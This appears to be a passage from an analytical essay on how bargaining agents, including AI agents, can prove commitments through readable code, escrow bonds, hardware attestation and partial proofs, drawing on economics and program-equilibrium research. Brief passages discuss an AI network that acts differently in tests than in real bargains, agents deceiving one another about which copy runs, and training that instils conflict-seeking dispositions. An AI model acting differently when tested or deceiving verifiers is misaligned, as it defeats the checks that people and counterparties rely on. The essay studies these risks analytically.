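Hughes and Williams (2008), in *Commitments and disclosure in oligopolies*, study disclosure among firms that make commitments before they decide how much to produce. In the paper, a commitment is any device that changes a firm's incentives to produce, including forward contracts, borrowing, research spending, managers' pay and cost allocation.

Managers' pay can be such a device. *Delegating Disclosure and Control* (Bagnoli and Watts, 2011) describes owners who pay a manager partly according to revenue instead of profit alone. The manager then sells more than a profit-maximizing manager would, whatever the rival does. A rival that anticipates this cuts its own output, and the first firm's profits rise even though its manager no longer tries to maximize them. The owners commit themselves by hiring someone with different incentives, much like the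 head office that gives its buyer a fixed limit.

Firms that have made such commitments have good reason to reveal them. Bagnoli and Watts report that Hughes and Williams found that firms voluntarily disclose their arrangements with managers when disclosure is free, and continue to do so when it costs a little. Disclosure also continues if the commitments bring large benefits unrelated to competition, or if owners have enough different commitment devices. These results fit the graded version of the demand game. A rival can adjust its output by small amounts, so a firm can gain from even a modest change in what its rival believes.

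If commitments serve only to gain an advantage over rivals, disclosure leads to what Hughes and Williams call "Stackelberg warfare", after Stackelberg's model in which one firm sets its output first and the other adapts. Each firm tries to be the leader. In the two-firm example above, each would sell 2.4 units forward and produce 4.8, lowering the price from 4 to 2.4 and each firm's profit from 16 to 11.52. Both would be better off if neither could commit, but each gains by committing regardless of what the other does.

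Most devices also have ordinary business purposes. Research spending, for example, can make a firm more productive as well as convince a rival that the firm will expand. The amount that best deters the rival may not be the amount that is best for the research, so a firm that relies on one device has to compromise. Hughes and Williams show that this conflict disappears in the limit as the number of devices grows, provided firms disclose them. Firms then get the full strategic effect and fully achieve their other goals.

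For example, suppose a firm has to move its devices a total of 4 steps away from their best ordinary settings to get the strategic effect it wants, and the loss on each device is the square of the distance it moves. With one device, the loss is 16. With four devices moving one step each, the total loss is 4, and with sixteen moving a quarter step each, it is 1.

Hughes and Williams conclude that disclosure in this setting raises social welfare. In the two-firm example, the firms together lose about 9 units of profit, but their customers gain about 14 from lower prices and greater output. The demand game has no customers who benefit when both sides bargain harder, so this welfare result does not apply to it.

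Rivals may also respond to partial knowledge of a contract, and may even benefit from it. Bagnoli and Watts assume that rivals can see managers' pay contracts, but acknowledge that economists dispute this. They cite research showing that owners can get similar benefits when rivals know only that the owners have delegated the decision. That knowledge is far from proof of a specific commitment, but it can still change how a rival behaves.

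Disclosing a commitment is less attractive when it also reveals other information. Matsuno (2024), in *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, considers a leading firm that knows more than its rival about future demand. The firm can bind itself to a production plan and publish it, as Toyota does with its planned vehicle output. A large published plan discourages the rival from expanding, but it also suggests that demand will be strong, which encourages the rival to expand. In Matsuno's main model, the leader maximizes its cash flow and publishes its plan only when it expects sufficiently weak demand. A rival that sees no plan should therefore infer that demand is strong, not that the leader has no plan.

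### Commitments that nobody chose for the bargain

Some agents are bound for reasons other than bargaining. A buyer may have a spending limit only because its owner wants to control costs, and a producer may sign a forward contract only to reduce risk. Such commitments can exist even when the other side cannot see them. An unproven claim of commitment from such an agent is therefore more plausible than one from an agent that could freely choose whether to commit.

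Reputational bargaining models assume that stubborn agents exist, so each side thinks there is some chance that the other is a "commitment type" that will never change its demand. Flexible players can imitate these types by repeating the same demand, and a player that changes its demand may struggle to convince anyone that it is stubborn. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) cites Abreu and Gul's result that players obtain the Rubinstein payoffs, the shares they would reach in a standard model of alternating offers, as long as some commitment types demand those payoffs. The possibility of stubborn types can therefore affect a bargain even when neither player is stubborn.

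AI systems could acquire similar dispositions in training. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's. It describes an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept a settlement it dislikes. If two such agents wanted different settlements, they would behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither had chosen to commit. Clifton thinks preferences this extreme are unlikely, but milder versions would also make agents more willing to fight.

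Clifton suggests two ways training might produce these preferences. If developers select agents for doing better than their opponents, an agent can improve its chances of being selected by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's score by more. An agent that learns from human choices might also copy biases toward conflict that those people would not endorse. In either case, the agent would not have considered whether it could later prove its disposition to anyone.

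An owner's instructions can be harder to classify. An owner that sets a limit of 7 units to get better deals is making a strategic choice on the agent's behalf, and has the same reason to make the limit provable as an agent would. An owner that sets the limit for accounting reasons may never have thought about proof. A receiver that knows why owners usually set such limits can therefore judge an unproven claim better than one that knows only how common the limits are.

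An agent with a fixed disposition still has a reason to prove that disposition once it is in a bargain. Clifton suggests that advanced AI systems might let others inspect copies of them until those others understood the systems' commitments. If every bound agent could do this without loss, full proof would again be an equilibrium, in which the receiver could infer that an agent offering no proof was flexible. But the receiver could no longer argue that an agent without proof would never have bound itself. And if training had left at least 40 percent of agents bound to a demand of 7, the equilibrium in which nobody offers proof would be possible again.

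## What code, escrow and attestation can prove

The argument so far has assumed that committed senders have a proof to show. An AI agent could offer a receiver its source code, money in escrow that the agent loses if it backs down, or attestation, which is a signed statement from hardware about the program it is running. Each can establish a fact about the sender, but a receiver that gives up 7 units needs that fact to show that the sender would not settle for 5.

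### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player can cooperate or defect, and defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 unit but lowers its opponent's by 2. Each player gets 2 units if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. In the ordinary game both players defect, because each gets more by defecting whatever the other does.

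Suppose both players submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate. A player who submitted a different text would face defection and get at most 1 unit, so neither gains by switching. Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

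Comparing texts is fragile. If one player adds a comment to its copy of CliqueBot, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this with programs that try to prove what the opponent will do. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

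Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each is looking for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this implication, so it can also prove P, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

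Simulation is a simpler method, but two programs that each simulate the other before moving would never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the move that results. If that probability is one in ten, two such programs stop after ten runs on average. The innermost run cooperates and every outer run copies it, so both players cooperate.

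The receiver in the demand game has an easier task, because it only needs to know what the sender's program does after a refusal. The receiver should accept 3 units if the program would end the bargain, and refuse if the program would go on to accept 5.

No general method can work out what every possible program will do, but a sender that wants to be believed can submit a short program whose behavior is obvious. The receiver can then treat a needlessly complicated program as it would treat silence. Reading the program still does not show that it is the one that will do the bargaining, or that nobody can replace it partway through.

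### When the program is a neural network

Most current AI agents have no line of code that specifies what they will do after a refusal. Their behavior depends on the weights of a neural network, which are numbers set by training. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain that program equilibrium has remained largely theoretical for such systems because the weights have no readable structure and different sets of weights can produce the same behavior. They add that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation and has no clear meaning.

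Lin and colleagues write each agent's strategy as ordinary source code. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and improves it using game scores and software tests. The method solved several small coordination games and a grid-world task in which agents must cooperate to collect food. Lin and colleagues call the language model an approximate interpreter, so its reading of a program is good evidence about the program but not proof.

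The receiver could also test a copy of the network. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that agents that can't interpret each other could still simulate situations in which the other could betray them. In the demand game, the receiver could refuse the copy's demand 100 times. If the copy stood firm every time, the receiver could be 95 percent confident that it backs down in less than 3 percent of such cases.

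That figure assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the real bargain. A network that can tell a test from a real bargain could stand firm in every test and still back down later. The essay expresses doubt that even a much more capable system could read a complex network's intentions, since researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm and still mostly cannot explain its behavior. Another commenter objects that the worm map lacks connection strengths, which an AI system's weights would supply.

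### Money in escrow

Escrow works even if the receiver doesn't understand how the sender thinks. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for paid work, in which an agent that wants a computation done deposits the payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that enforces its own terms. The agent doing the work submits a cryptographic proof of completion, which the contract verifies before releasing the money. Neither agent has to trust the other, which matters because an agent can't sue or be sued.

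A sender can use the same device to bind itself by depositing a bond that the contract destroys if the sender accepts less than 7 units. The receiver checks that the bond is there, what triggers its loss, and whether anyone can withdraw it early.

If the receiver resists, a sender that stands firm gets 0 and keeps its bond, while one that backs down gets 5 minus the bond. The sender is therefore bound only if the bond is more than 5. With a bond of 4, the sender gets 1 unit by backing down, so it will back down, and a receiver that knows this will resist. With a bond of 6, backing down leaves the sender 1 unit worse off than standing firm, so its demand is credible.

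The size of the bond needed depends on how much the sender loses by standing firm. If the sender lost 5 units in a collapse instead of ending up with nothing, the bond would have to be more than 10. If a collapse did leave it with nothing, but the contract caught only 80 percent of violations, the bond would have to be more than 6.25.

These figures assume that an equal split is the only alternative to the demand. A receiver that can make counteroffers might offer 6.1 units to a sender with a bond of 6. The sender would lose its bond but still gain 0.1 units, and the receiver would keep 3.9 units instead of 3. A bond of 7 prevents this, because no deal below 7 units could cover the loss.

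A secret refund can undo the proof. If an ally has promised to repay 4 of the 6 units, the sender stands to lose only 2, and backing down leaves it with 3. The receiver can see the bond but not the promise, so it can't tell how much the sender would actually lose.

A bond is also a weaker commitment if the forfeited money goes to the receiver. Suppose the bond is 6. After a refusal, the receiver can offer an equal split and promise to return 5.5 of the bond. The sender would end up with 4.5 and the receiver with 5.5, and both would do better than in a standoff. Schelling saw the same weakness in his house buyer's bet, where the person holding the bet could agree to cancel it. Destroying the forfeited money avoids this problem because nobody can give it back.

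The two sides could also get around the contract's condition by recording a split of 7 and 3, which keeps the bond safe, and having the sender return 2 units in a separate payment. A contract that can check only the recorded split would not detect the return payment. A receiver that expects the sender to agree can therefore refuse the demand and propose this arrangement.

### Is this the program that is running?

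Source code is of little use to a receiver if the sender is running something else. In an earlier post, Clifton suggested that advanced AI systems might let others inspect copies of them. A reader asked how an agent could tell a true copy from a fake. One author agreed that the question was important and said that, as far as they knew, work on agents with readable source code did not really address it. The post had assumed that very capable systems might solve the practical problem in ways people cannot foresee, but the author added that such systems might also find unforeseen ways to deceive one another.

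Remote attestation is a partial answer. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. Suppose a sender publishes a bargaining program and claims to be running it in such an environment. When the program loads, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it, a hash called the measurement, which would change if anyone altered the program.

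The receiver then sends a random number, called a nonce, that it has never used before. The hardware puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it with a protected key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the nonce prevents replays. Without it, a sender could run the published program once, save the signed report, load a different program, and show the old report to every receiver.

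The receiver uses the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that the signature came from genuine hardware, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with a fingerprint it has computed from the published program. The report can also include a hash of the program's input and output, which ties a particular demand to the program that made it. If everything matches and nobody has broken the hardware, the receiver knows which program produced the demand.

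In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a working system designed to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens for harmful or false content. They ran a public guardrail and a private agent together in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud, and let users of the messaging service Telegram request a proof during a chat. In tests they altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the agent's reply 100 times, and verification caught every change. Running in the protected environment slowed replies and screening by 34 percent on average. Producing a report took about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took about 0.005 seconds.

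In the same system, the guardrail for harmful content caught only 54 percent of unsafe material, so proof that it ran does not show that a reply is safe. The proof also did not cover the language models, which ran outside the protected environment. The measured code specified which outside services to call, but users had to trust those services to run the right model.

Some designs measure more of the agent. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), measures the agent's code, its language model, any add-on weights, its policy and the user's input. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a protocol that lets agents on Intel and AMD hardware verify each other. But a fingerprint of a neural network shows only which network is running, which is of little use to a receiver that can't predict what that network will do after a refusal.

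*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a measurement, or fingerprint of the code, is useful only to a verifier that knows which code it represents. An agent that keeps its code secret can prove that some code ran correctly, but not that the code has any particular property. One remedy is for an auditor to inspect the code inside a protected environment and attach the findings to the measurement. The verifier must then trust the auditor's judgment as well as the hardware.

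*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) checks behavior instead of code alone. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it has permission to do. These checks could expose an agent that has already broken a rule. In a single bargain, though, the receiver must decide before it can see what the sender does after a refusal.

### Binding an agent that nobody can read

A receiver may not need to predict the network if a short, readable program sits between the agent and the outside world and blocks any deal that gives the sender less than 7 units. Attestation can show that this program is running. Even if the network's reasoning leads it to accept 5, the program will block that deal.

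*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that combines attestation and escrow. The agent runs inside an "Airlock", a protected environment whose open software both parties check before they sign a contract. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract under every outcome in an agreed model. The Airlock checks the proof, which is easy even if the proof was hard to find, and performs the action only if the proof is valid.

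In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets only the consulate receive the passport. The Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro fee in escrow. When the agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that has no rating yet, it cannot prove that the booking meets the contract, so the Airlock blocks it. The agent then requests a rating, but the hotel gets only a 5, which rules it out. Once the agent proves that it has booked the trip and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

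Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold for any agent, including a malicious one, assuming that the Airlock's records match the outside world, the terms capture what the parties want, and the agent has no other way to act. They define the agent as "every process that runs for it", including the model, the code that drives the model, and anything either of them starts.

Bargainers could use the same method to enforce a refusal. "Never accept less than 7" limits the sender's actions, so the Airlock can enforce it by blocking deals below 7. It cannot enforce a threat to do something harmful if the other side refuses, because someone or something must carry out the threat, and blocking actions cannot make an unwilling agent perform one. An automatic mechanism can, however, make a payment or cancel a contract.

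Enforcement can also end too soon. The travel contract expires after 30 days. If a sender's limit also expired, a patient receiver could refuse the demand and wait for the limit to end. The receiver would therefore need to check the end date as well as the rule.

### What is in use

The hardware is already common. Phones use protected environments to guard fingerprints and encryption keys, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing". *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists a 2023 general design for remote attestation and a 2025 proposed standard format for signed statements. Two related specifications for reporting the results of checks were still drafts in May 2026.

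Attested agents are less established. Jin and colleagues ran theirs as a demonstration, and Ciliberto and colleagues have released code and computer-checked proofs for a design that covers one agent under one contract. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks an agent's model, tools and instructions before it runs, but only in a simulation and without signed reports. The system does not check a second agent if the request is passed on to one.

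*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a protocol for agents that trade on public blockchains, from its launch in January 2026 to mid-May. The protocol specifies registries for agents' identities, customer feedback and independent checks, which can include hardware attestation. More than 170,000 agents registered on three blockchains in that time. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had both a valid registration file and a working service address. The study found no live version of the registry for independent checks. A receiver meeting one of these agents in May could look up its identity but could not use the protocol to check what program it was running.

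### A proven part and a whole agent

Code, escrow and attestation each prove something about one component, such as a program, a deposit or a processor, but the sender's claim is about everything that could act on its behalf. "I cannot accept less than 7" is false if the sender can still accept 5 through any person, program or agreement connected with it.

The sender's owner may be able to override the program. An owner who would rather have 5 units than nothing has a reason to step in after a refusal, when the commitment is supposed to hold. Even a genuine attested program may not bind the owner, who might call the receiver and make the deal directly.

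Another copy of the agent may also have the authority to settle. In the discussion of Clifton's post, a reader suggested inspecting the code on the machine an agent was communicating from, but noted that this might still be a modified copy and that the other side might have to track every copy, including offline ones that could start up later. Public registries do not solve this, because registration shows that an agent exists but doesn't prove that its owner has no others. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of wallets owned 58.5 percent of the registered agents, so one owner can easily have many.

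Side contracts are a further problem. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) shows that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to letting it commit first while the others respond. But a player can deploy more than one contract, and *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows that an extra contract can change the outcome of a game that looks secure on its own. The paper compares two smart contracts for online sales that do nearly the same job. One withstands side contract attacks, but with the other, a seller can use a side contract to force the buyer to reject goods already received and lose a deposit.

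Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if its outcome stays the same when every player can add a contract. They can test this efficiently for two-player games in which both players see every move, but the general problem is computationally intractable. A receiver may therefore understand the sender's visible contract perfectly and still be unable to work out how other contracts could affect it.

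To close any of these gaps, a sender must prove that something does not exist, which is much harder than proving that something does. A sender that shows its program still cannot show every place where a second one might be. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises the same concern about an agent that rebuilds itself so that others can read it. The agent could first have secretly changed something in its surroundings, and inspecting the agent afterwards would not reveal the change.

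A sender can sometimes prove who has control instead of having to prove a negative. Suppose the 10 units are on a ledger that will release them only with a signature from one key. A protected environment creates the key, never reveals it, and runs a program that will not sign any division that gives the sender less than 7. Even if copies of the sender exist or its owner wants to settle, none of them can divide the units. The receiver needs to check only the ledger's rules, the key's origin and the program.

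This works best for assets that a key can control. It is much less useful if the sender is offering labor or threatening an attack, because no single key controls those. Even for money on a ledger, the owner could agree to return 2 units from another account. The proof rules out some of the ways the sender could back down, but not all of them.

### How much a partial proof is worth

An incomplete proof can still persuade the receiver. Economists call it partial verifiability when a sender can prove some features of a commitment but not others. Suppose a sender can prove that it runs a program that refuses less than 7, but nobody can prove whether an owner can override the program. The receiver should then estimate what share of the agents that show this proof have no override, and accept if that share is at least 40 percent, the acceptance threshold in the demand game.

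Suppose that of 100 senders, 30 run the program with no override, 20 run it with a hidden override, and 50 do not run it. If every sender that runs it shows its proof, 60 percent of those showing proof are really bound. A receiver that resisted them would get 5 units in 40 percent of cases and nothing in the rest, or 2 on average, so it accepts 3. The 20 senders with an override bluff successfully, and the 50 without the program settle for 5.

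Some of those 50 might then install the program and keep an override. The receiver will tolerate up to 45 of them, because the 30 bound senders would still make up exactly 40 percent of the 75 who show the proof. With a 46th, the share falls below the threshold, so the receiver resists everyone who shows the proof and the 30 bound senders get nothing. If anyone can easily install the program while keeping an override, showing the program becomes little better than cheap talk.

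Whether the receiver should treat a sender's silence about overrides as a sign that it has one depends on what senders could have proven. If nobody can prove the absence of an override, silence is not a bad sign, and the receiver has to rely on how common overrides are. If senders can prove that a sealed key has sole control of the units, those without overrides have a reason to do so. A sender that proves what its program is, but not that the key has sole control, then looks as though it has kept an override.

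A sender that can choose whether to keep an override has good reason to keep it, just as it has good reason to avoid any commitment it cannot prove. A partial proof is therefore most persuasive when keeping an override has other disadvantages, such as the risk that a thief could use it to steal the owner's money.

### Committing to a set of actions

*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a general model of this problem. A leader can build a reputation for how it acts, but outsiders cannot tell some of its actions apart. In one example, a guard can stand at a visible post or at either of two hidden ones. An attacker can learn how often the guard is at the visible post, but not how the guard divides the remaining time between the hidden posts.

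Conitzer groups actions that look the same to outsiders. The leader can commit to how often it picks an action from each group, but within a group it will pick whichever action suits it best, because nobody would notice. In the demand game, running the program with an override and running it without one belong to the same group, so a proof of the program does not stop the sender from choosing the override.

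He works through a game in which the leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, its best row whatever the follower does. The follower responds with B, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader can play a and b half the time each. The follower is then indifferent between A and B. Conitzer assumes the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor by choosing A, so the leader gets 6.5 on average.

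Now suppose the follower cannot tell a from b, or c from d. A promise to play b is worthless, because the leader would always play a instead. The leader can still commit to playing c or d half the time. Its best result comes when it plays a and d equally often and the follower mixes A and B equally. The leader then earns 4.5 when it plays a and 2.5 when it plays d, for an average of 3.5. It has no reason to switch secretly from d to c, which would also earn 2.5. Partial commitment therefore earns the leader 1.5 units more than no commitment and 3 units less than full commitment.

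Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a leader that publicly commits to a set of actions and later chooses one of them. They apply the model to two firms whose price is 4 minus their total output and whose costs per unit fall as they produce more. If neither can commit, each produces about 0.45 units and earns about 0.12. If the leader commits to producing at least 1.5, its rival produces nothing. The leader would then prefer to produce less, but it is bound to produce 1.5 and earns 0.15.

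A proven minimum can therefore achieve much of what an exact commitment would, but the receiver will push the sender down to that minimum. Suppose a sender in the demand game demands 7 units, but its program blocks only deals that give it less than 6. A receiver that can make counteroffers will refuse, offer the sender 6, and keep 4 units instead of 3.

Bizzotto and colleagues find that a leader choosing among unbroken ranges never does worse than in its worst outcome without commitment. This guarantee can fail when the sets have gaps. In one example with the same two firms, the leader must commit either to an output above 1/8 and up to 1/3, or to an output outside that range. If it chooses the second set and its rival expects an output of 1/8, the rival produces about 0.73. The leader's best response would be about 0.23, but it has ruled that out, so it produces 1/8 and earns about 0.02.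 To avoid this, it may choose the first set, produce 1/3 and earn about 0.08, which is less than the 0.12 it would have earned if it could not commit.

A badly written rule could trap a sender in the same way. Suppose the sender's program blocks every deal that gives it more than 3 but less than 7 units, but the program's author forgot to block deals that give it 3 or less. A receiver that reads the program can refuse the demand and offer 3. The sender would have got 5 without a commitment, but its program blocks an equal split, so it takes 3 rather than nothing.

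## Costly proofs and agents that cannot prove

A committed agent may have good reasons to offer no proof. The effort of producing one could outweigh the benefit, or the agent could be running on a machine that cannot produce one. A receiver that knows this should not treat every sender without proof as flexible. The missing proof may still be evidence of flexibility, but that evidence is weaker when more committed agents have such a reason.

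### When proof has a price

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and a 1983 paper by Verrecchia study sellers who must pay to disclose what they know. A fixed cost discourages the weakest sellers first, because they gain the least from proof.

The effect appears in the graded version of the demand game, where the receiver concedes more to a sender that seems more firmly bound. Earlier, the sender captured the whole concession and could get up to 10 units. Suppose it now gets 5 units plus twice its estimated strength, so its payoff ranges from 5, the equal split, to 7. Strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and proving it costs c units.

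Let T be the strength at which a sender is indifferent between proof and silence. Proof earns it 5 + 2T − c. The silent senders are those with strengths from 0 to T, which average T/2, so silence earns 5 + T. These are equal when

T = c.

If proof costs 0.5 units, senders with strength below 0.5 stay silent, and the receiver estimates their strength at 0.25. If proof were free, the estimate would fall to 0. If proof costs 1 unit or more, no sender offers it, and the estimate stays at the overall average of 0.5. This agrees with the general rule in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that disclosure stops once its cost reaches the gap between the best value and the average.

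The cutoff depends on the cost relative to the stakes. If the sender could capture the whole concession, as it did earlier, the cutoff would be only 0.4c. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes two results of Verrecchia's that agree with this. The cutoff rises with the cost of disclosure, and it falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms a firm more.

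Senders as a group lose from costly proof in this example. Their average payoff before costs is 6 units with or without proof, because the receiver's estimates are right on average. When proof costs 0.5 units, half of them buy it, and the average payoff falls to 5.75. A sender with strength 0.6 ends up with 5.7 units, compared with 6 if proof did not exist, but it still buys proof because silence would now earn it only 5.5. Jovanovic similarly concludes that sellers disclose more than is best for society, though he cautions that this seems to depend on special features of his model, such as the impossibility of misrepresentation.

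Costly proof is less wasteful when it prevents a conflict. In the original demand game with a prior of 0.3, the receiver resists unproven claims, so a committed sender that offers no proof gets nothing. A committed sender will therefore provide any proof that costs less than 7 units, and an agent that offers none is still almost certainly flexible. A proof that costs 1 unit saves a bargain worth 10.

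With a prior of 0.5, the receiver may accept claims without proof, and a committed sender can then save the cost of proof, c, by saying nothing. Proof is worth its cost only if the receiver would otherwise resist with a probability above c/7. For a proof that costs 0.1 units, this threshold is one bargain in 70. Even a low-cost proof can therefore go unused where bluffing already works.

### Agents with nothing to show

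Silence is also ambiguous when the receiver does not know whether the sender has evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed one answer, which is that investors cannot tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and appear uninformed.

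In the demand game, the equivalent of the uninformed manager is a committed agent that cannot prove its commitment. Let p be the prior and h the share of committed agents that can prove it. If all of those do so, the silent senders are the remaining committed agents, p(1 − h) of the total, and all the flexible ones, 1 − p. The posterior after silence is therefore

p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + 1 − p).

With a prior of 0.5, this simplifies to (1 − h)/(2 − h), which is at or above the acceptance threshold of 0.4 as long as h, the share of committed agents who can prove their commitments, is no more than one-third. In that range, the receiver accepts unproven claims, so flexible senders bluff successfully. With a prior of 0.8, bluffs succeed as long as h is no more than five-sixths.

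The table shows what happens at a prior of 0.5 as more committed agents become able to prove it.

| Committed agents able to prove | Chance that a silent sender is committed | Response to silence | Bargains that end in conflict | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Accept | 0% | 3 |
| 30% | 41% | Accept | 0% | 3 |
| 40% | 38% | Resist | 30% | 3.1 |
| 70% | 23% | Resist | 15% | 3.55 |
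| 90% | 9% | Resist | 5% | 3.85 |
| 100% | 0% | Resist | 0% | 4 |

The receiver abruptly stops accepting unproven claims between 30 and 40 percent, and every committed agent without proof then ends up in conflict. The average payoff of committed agents falls from 7 to 2.8, while the receiver gains only 0.1. At 40 percent, the receiver is right to resist, even though more than a third of the senders who offer no proof are telling the truth.

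In the graded game, silence loses value more gradually. Suppose a share q of senders can prove their strength for free, and having evidence is unrelated to being strong. The silent group then contains senders without evidence, whose strength averages 0.5, and senders below some cutoff T that are hiding theirs, whose strength averages T/2. A sender at the cutoff must gain nothing by proving its strength, so T equals the average strength of the whole silent group:

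T = ((1 − q) × 0.5 + qT × T/2) / ((1 − q) + qT).

The solution is T = r/(1 + r), where r is the square root of 1 − q. The cutoff is about 0.41 when half of senders have evidence, about 0.24 when 90 percent do, and about 0.09 when 99 percent do. A few senders who have no evidence can make it possible for many others to hide theirs. When 90 percent have evidence, about two-thirds of silent senders are hiding it.

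The receiver can also be too skeptical. Smith notes that the equilibrium estimate after silence is the lowest that any disclosure policy could justify. So when half of senders lack evidence, a receiver that estimates the average strength of silent senders at less than 0.41 is making a mistake, whatever it believes about which senders hide their evidence.

A sender's later behavior can reveal that it was withholding proof. Jung and Kwon point out that if investors learn bad news from another source and the manager then releases information showing that things are not quite so bad, the manager must have been withholding that information. In the graded game, a sender with strength 0.3 may stay silent while the receiver's estimate is 0.41. If a rumor lowers the estimate to 0.2, the sender has a reason to produce its proof. Doing so shows that it had the proof, or could have obtained it, all along.

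### One condition for both problems

*Random Disclosure Costs* treats missing evidence as a special case of costly proof. Each sender has a cost of proof that the receiver cannot observe, and this cost is infinite for a sender with no evidence. The paper proves that full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if, with probability one, each sender's value exceeds the worst possible value by at least the sender's cost.

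In the graded game, the value of a sender of strength s is 2s above the worst case. A fixed cost of 0.01 units for proof fails the test, because it exceeds the most that senders with strengths below 0.005 could gain from proof. But the failure does little harm here, since only senders with strengths below 0.01 stay silent.

A larger cost can pass the test if it is smaller for weaker senders. If proof costs s/2 units, every sender can bear it, and full disclosure is the only equilibrium. If it costs 1.5s, full disclosure is still an equilibrium, but so is silence from every sender. If all stay silent, each gets 6 units, and even the strongest would get only 5.5 by proving its strength.

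When there are several equilibria, *Random Disclosure Costs* tests them by asking whether senders could propose a better interpretation of silence that receivers would have reason to believe. Full disclosure fails this test whenever an equilibrium with some silence also exists. The same reasoning applies to the demand game at a prior of 0.5. If every committed agent were paying for proof, all senders would gain if the receiver went back to accepting unproven claims, and the receiver would have no reason to refuse, since half of the claims would be true.

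The condition also depends on how bad the worst case can be. Suppose values have no lower limit and very bad ones are fairly common. The average value of a silent group can then always be well below that of its best member, who will disclose despite the cost. *Random Disclosure Costs* gives an example in which no equilibrium has partial silence for any fixed cost below 1. Commitment strength can't fall below 0, so this effect doesn't restore full disclosure in the graded game.

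Both obstacles can occur together. If half of senders have no evidence and the rest must pay 0.5 units for proof, senders with evidence prove their commitment only when its strength is above about 0.69. Silent senders then have an average strength of about 0.44, close to the 0.5 that the receiver would have assumed anyway. The average would be 0.25 with the cost alone and 0.41 with the missing evidence alone.

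*Random Disclosure Costs* shows that senders whose proof costs too much could instead reveal their values by publicly wasting money, each spending exactly what its value is worth. They end up no better off than the worst sender, so the method has little appeal in the paper's model. It works better in the demand game. If the receiver accepts instead of resisting, a committed sender gains 7 units and a flexible one gains 2. A committed sender that first destroys slightly more than 2 units can be believed, because a flexible sender would lose by copying it. The committed sender ends up with almost 5 units instead of nothing, provided that nobody secretly refunds the loss.

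Data from companies suggest that silence can be quite weak evidence. *Random Disclosure Costs* fits the model to 19,060 yearly observations of whether managers forecast their firm's earnings. When managers stayed silent, the estimated value was only 0.11 standard deviations below what analysts had expected. Many managers also published bad forecasts, which they would never do if they all faced the same fixed cost. The estimate relies on the model's assumptions, including that managers care only about the current share price, but Smith notes that some may disclose bad news to avoid lawsuits or build a reputation for openness.

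### Not knowing what the receiver wants

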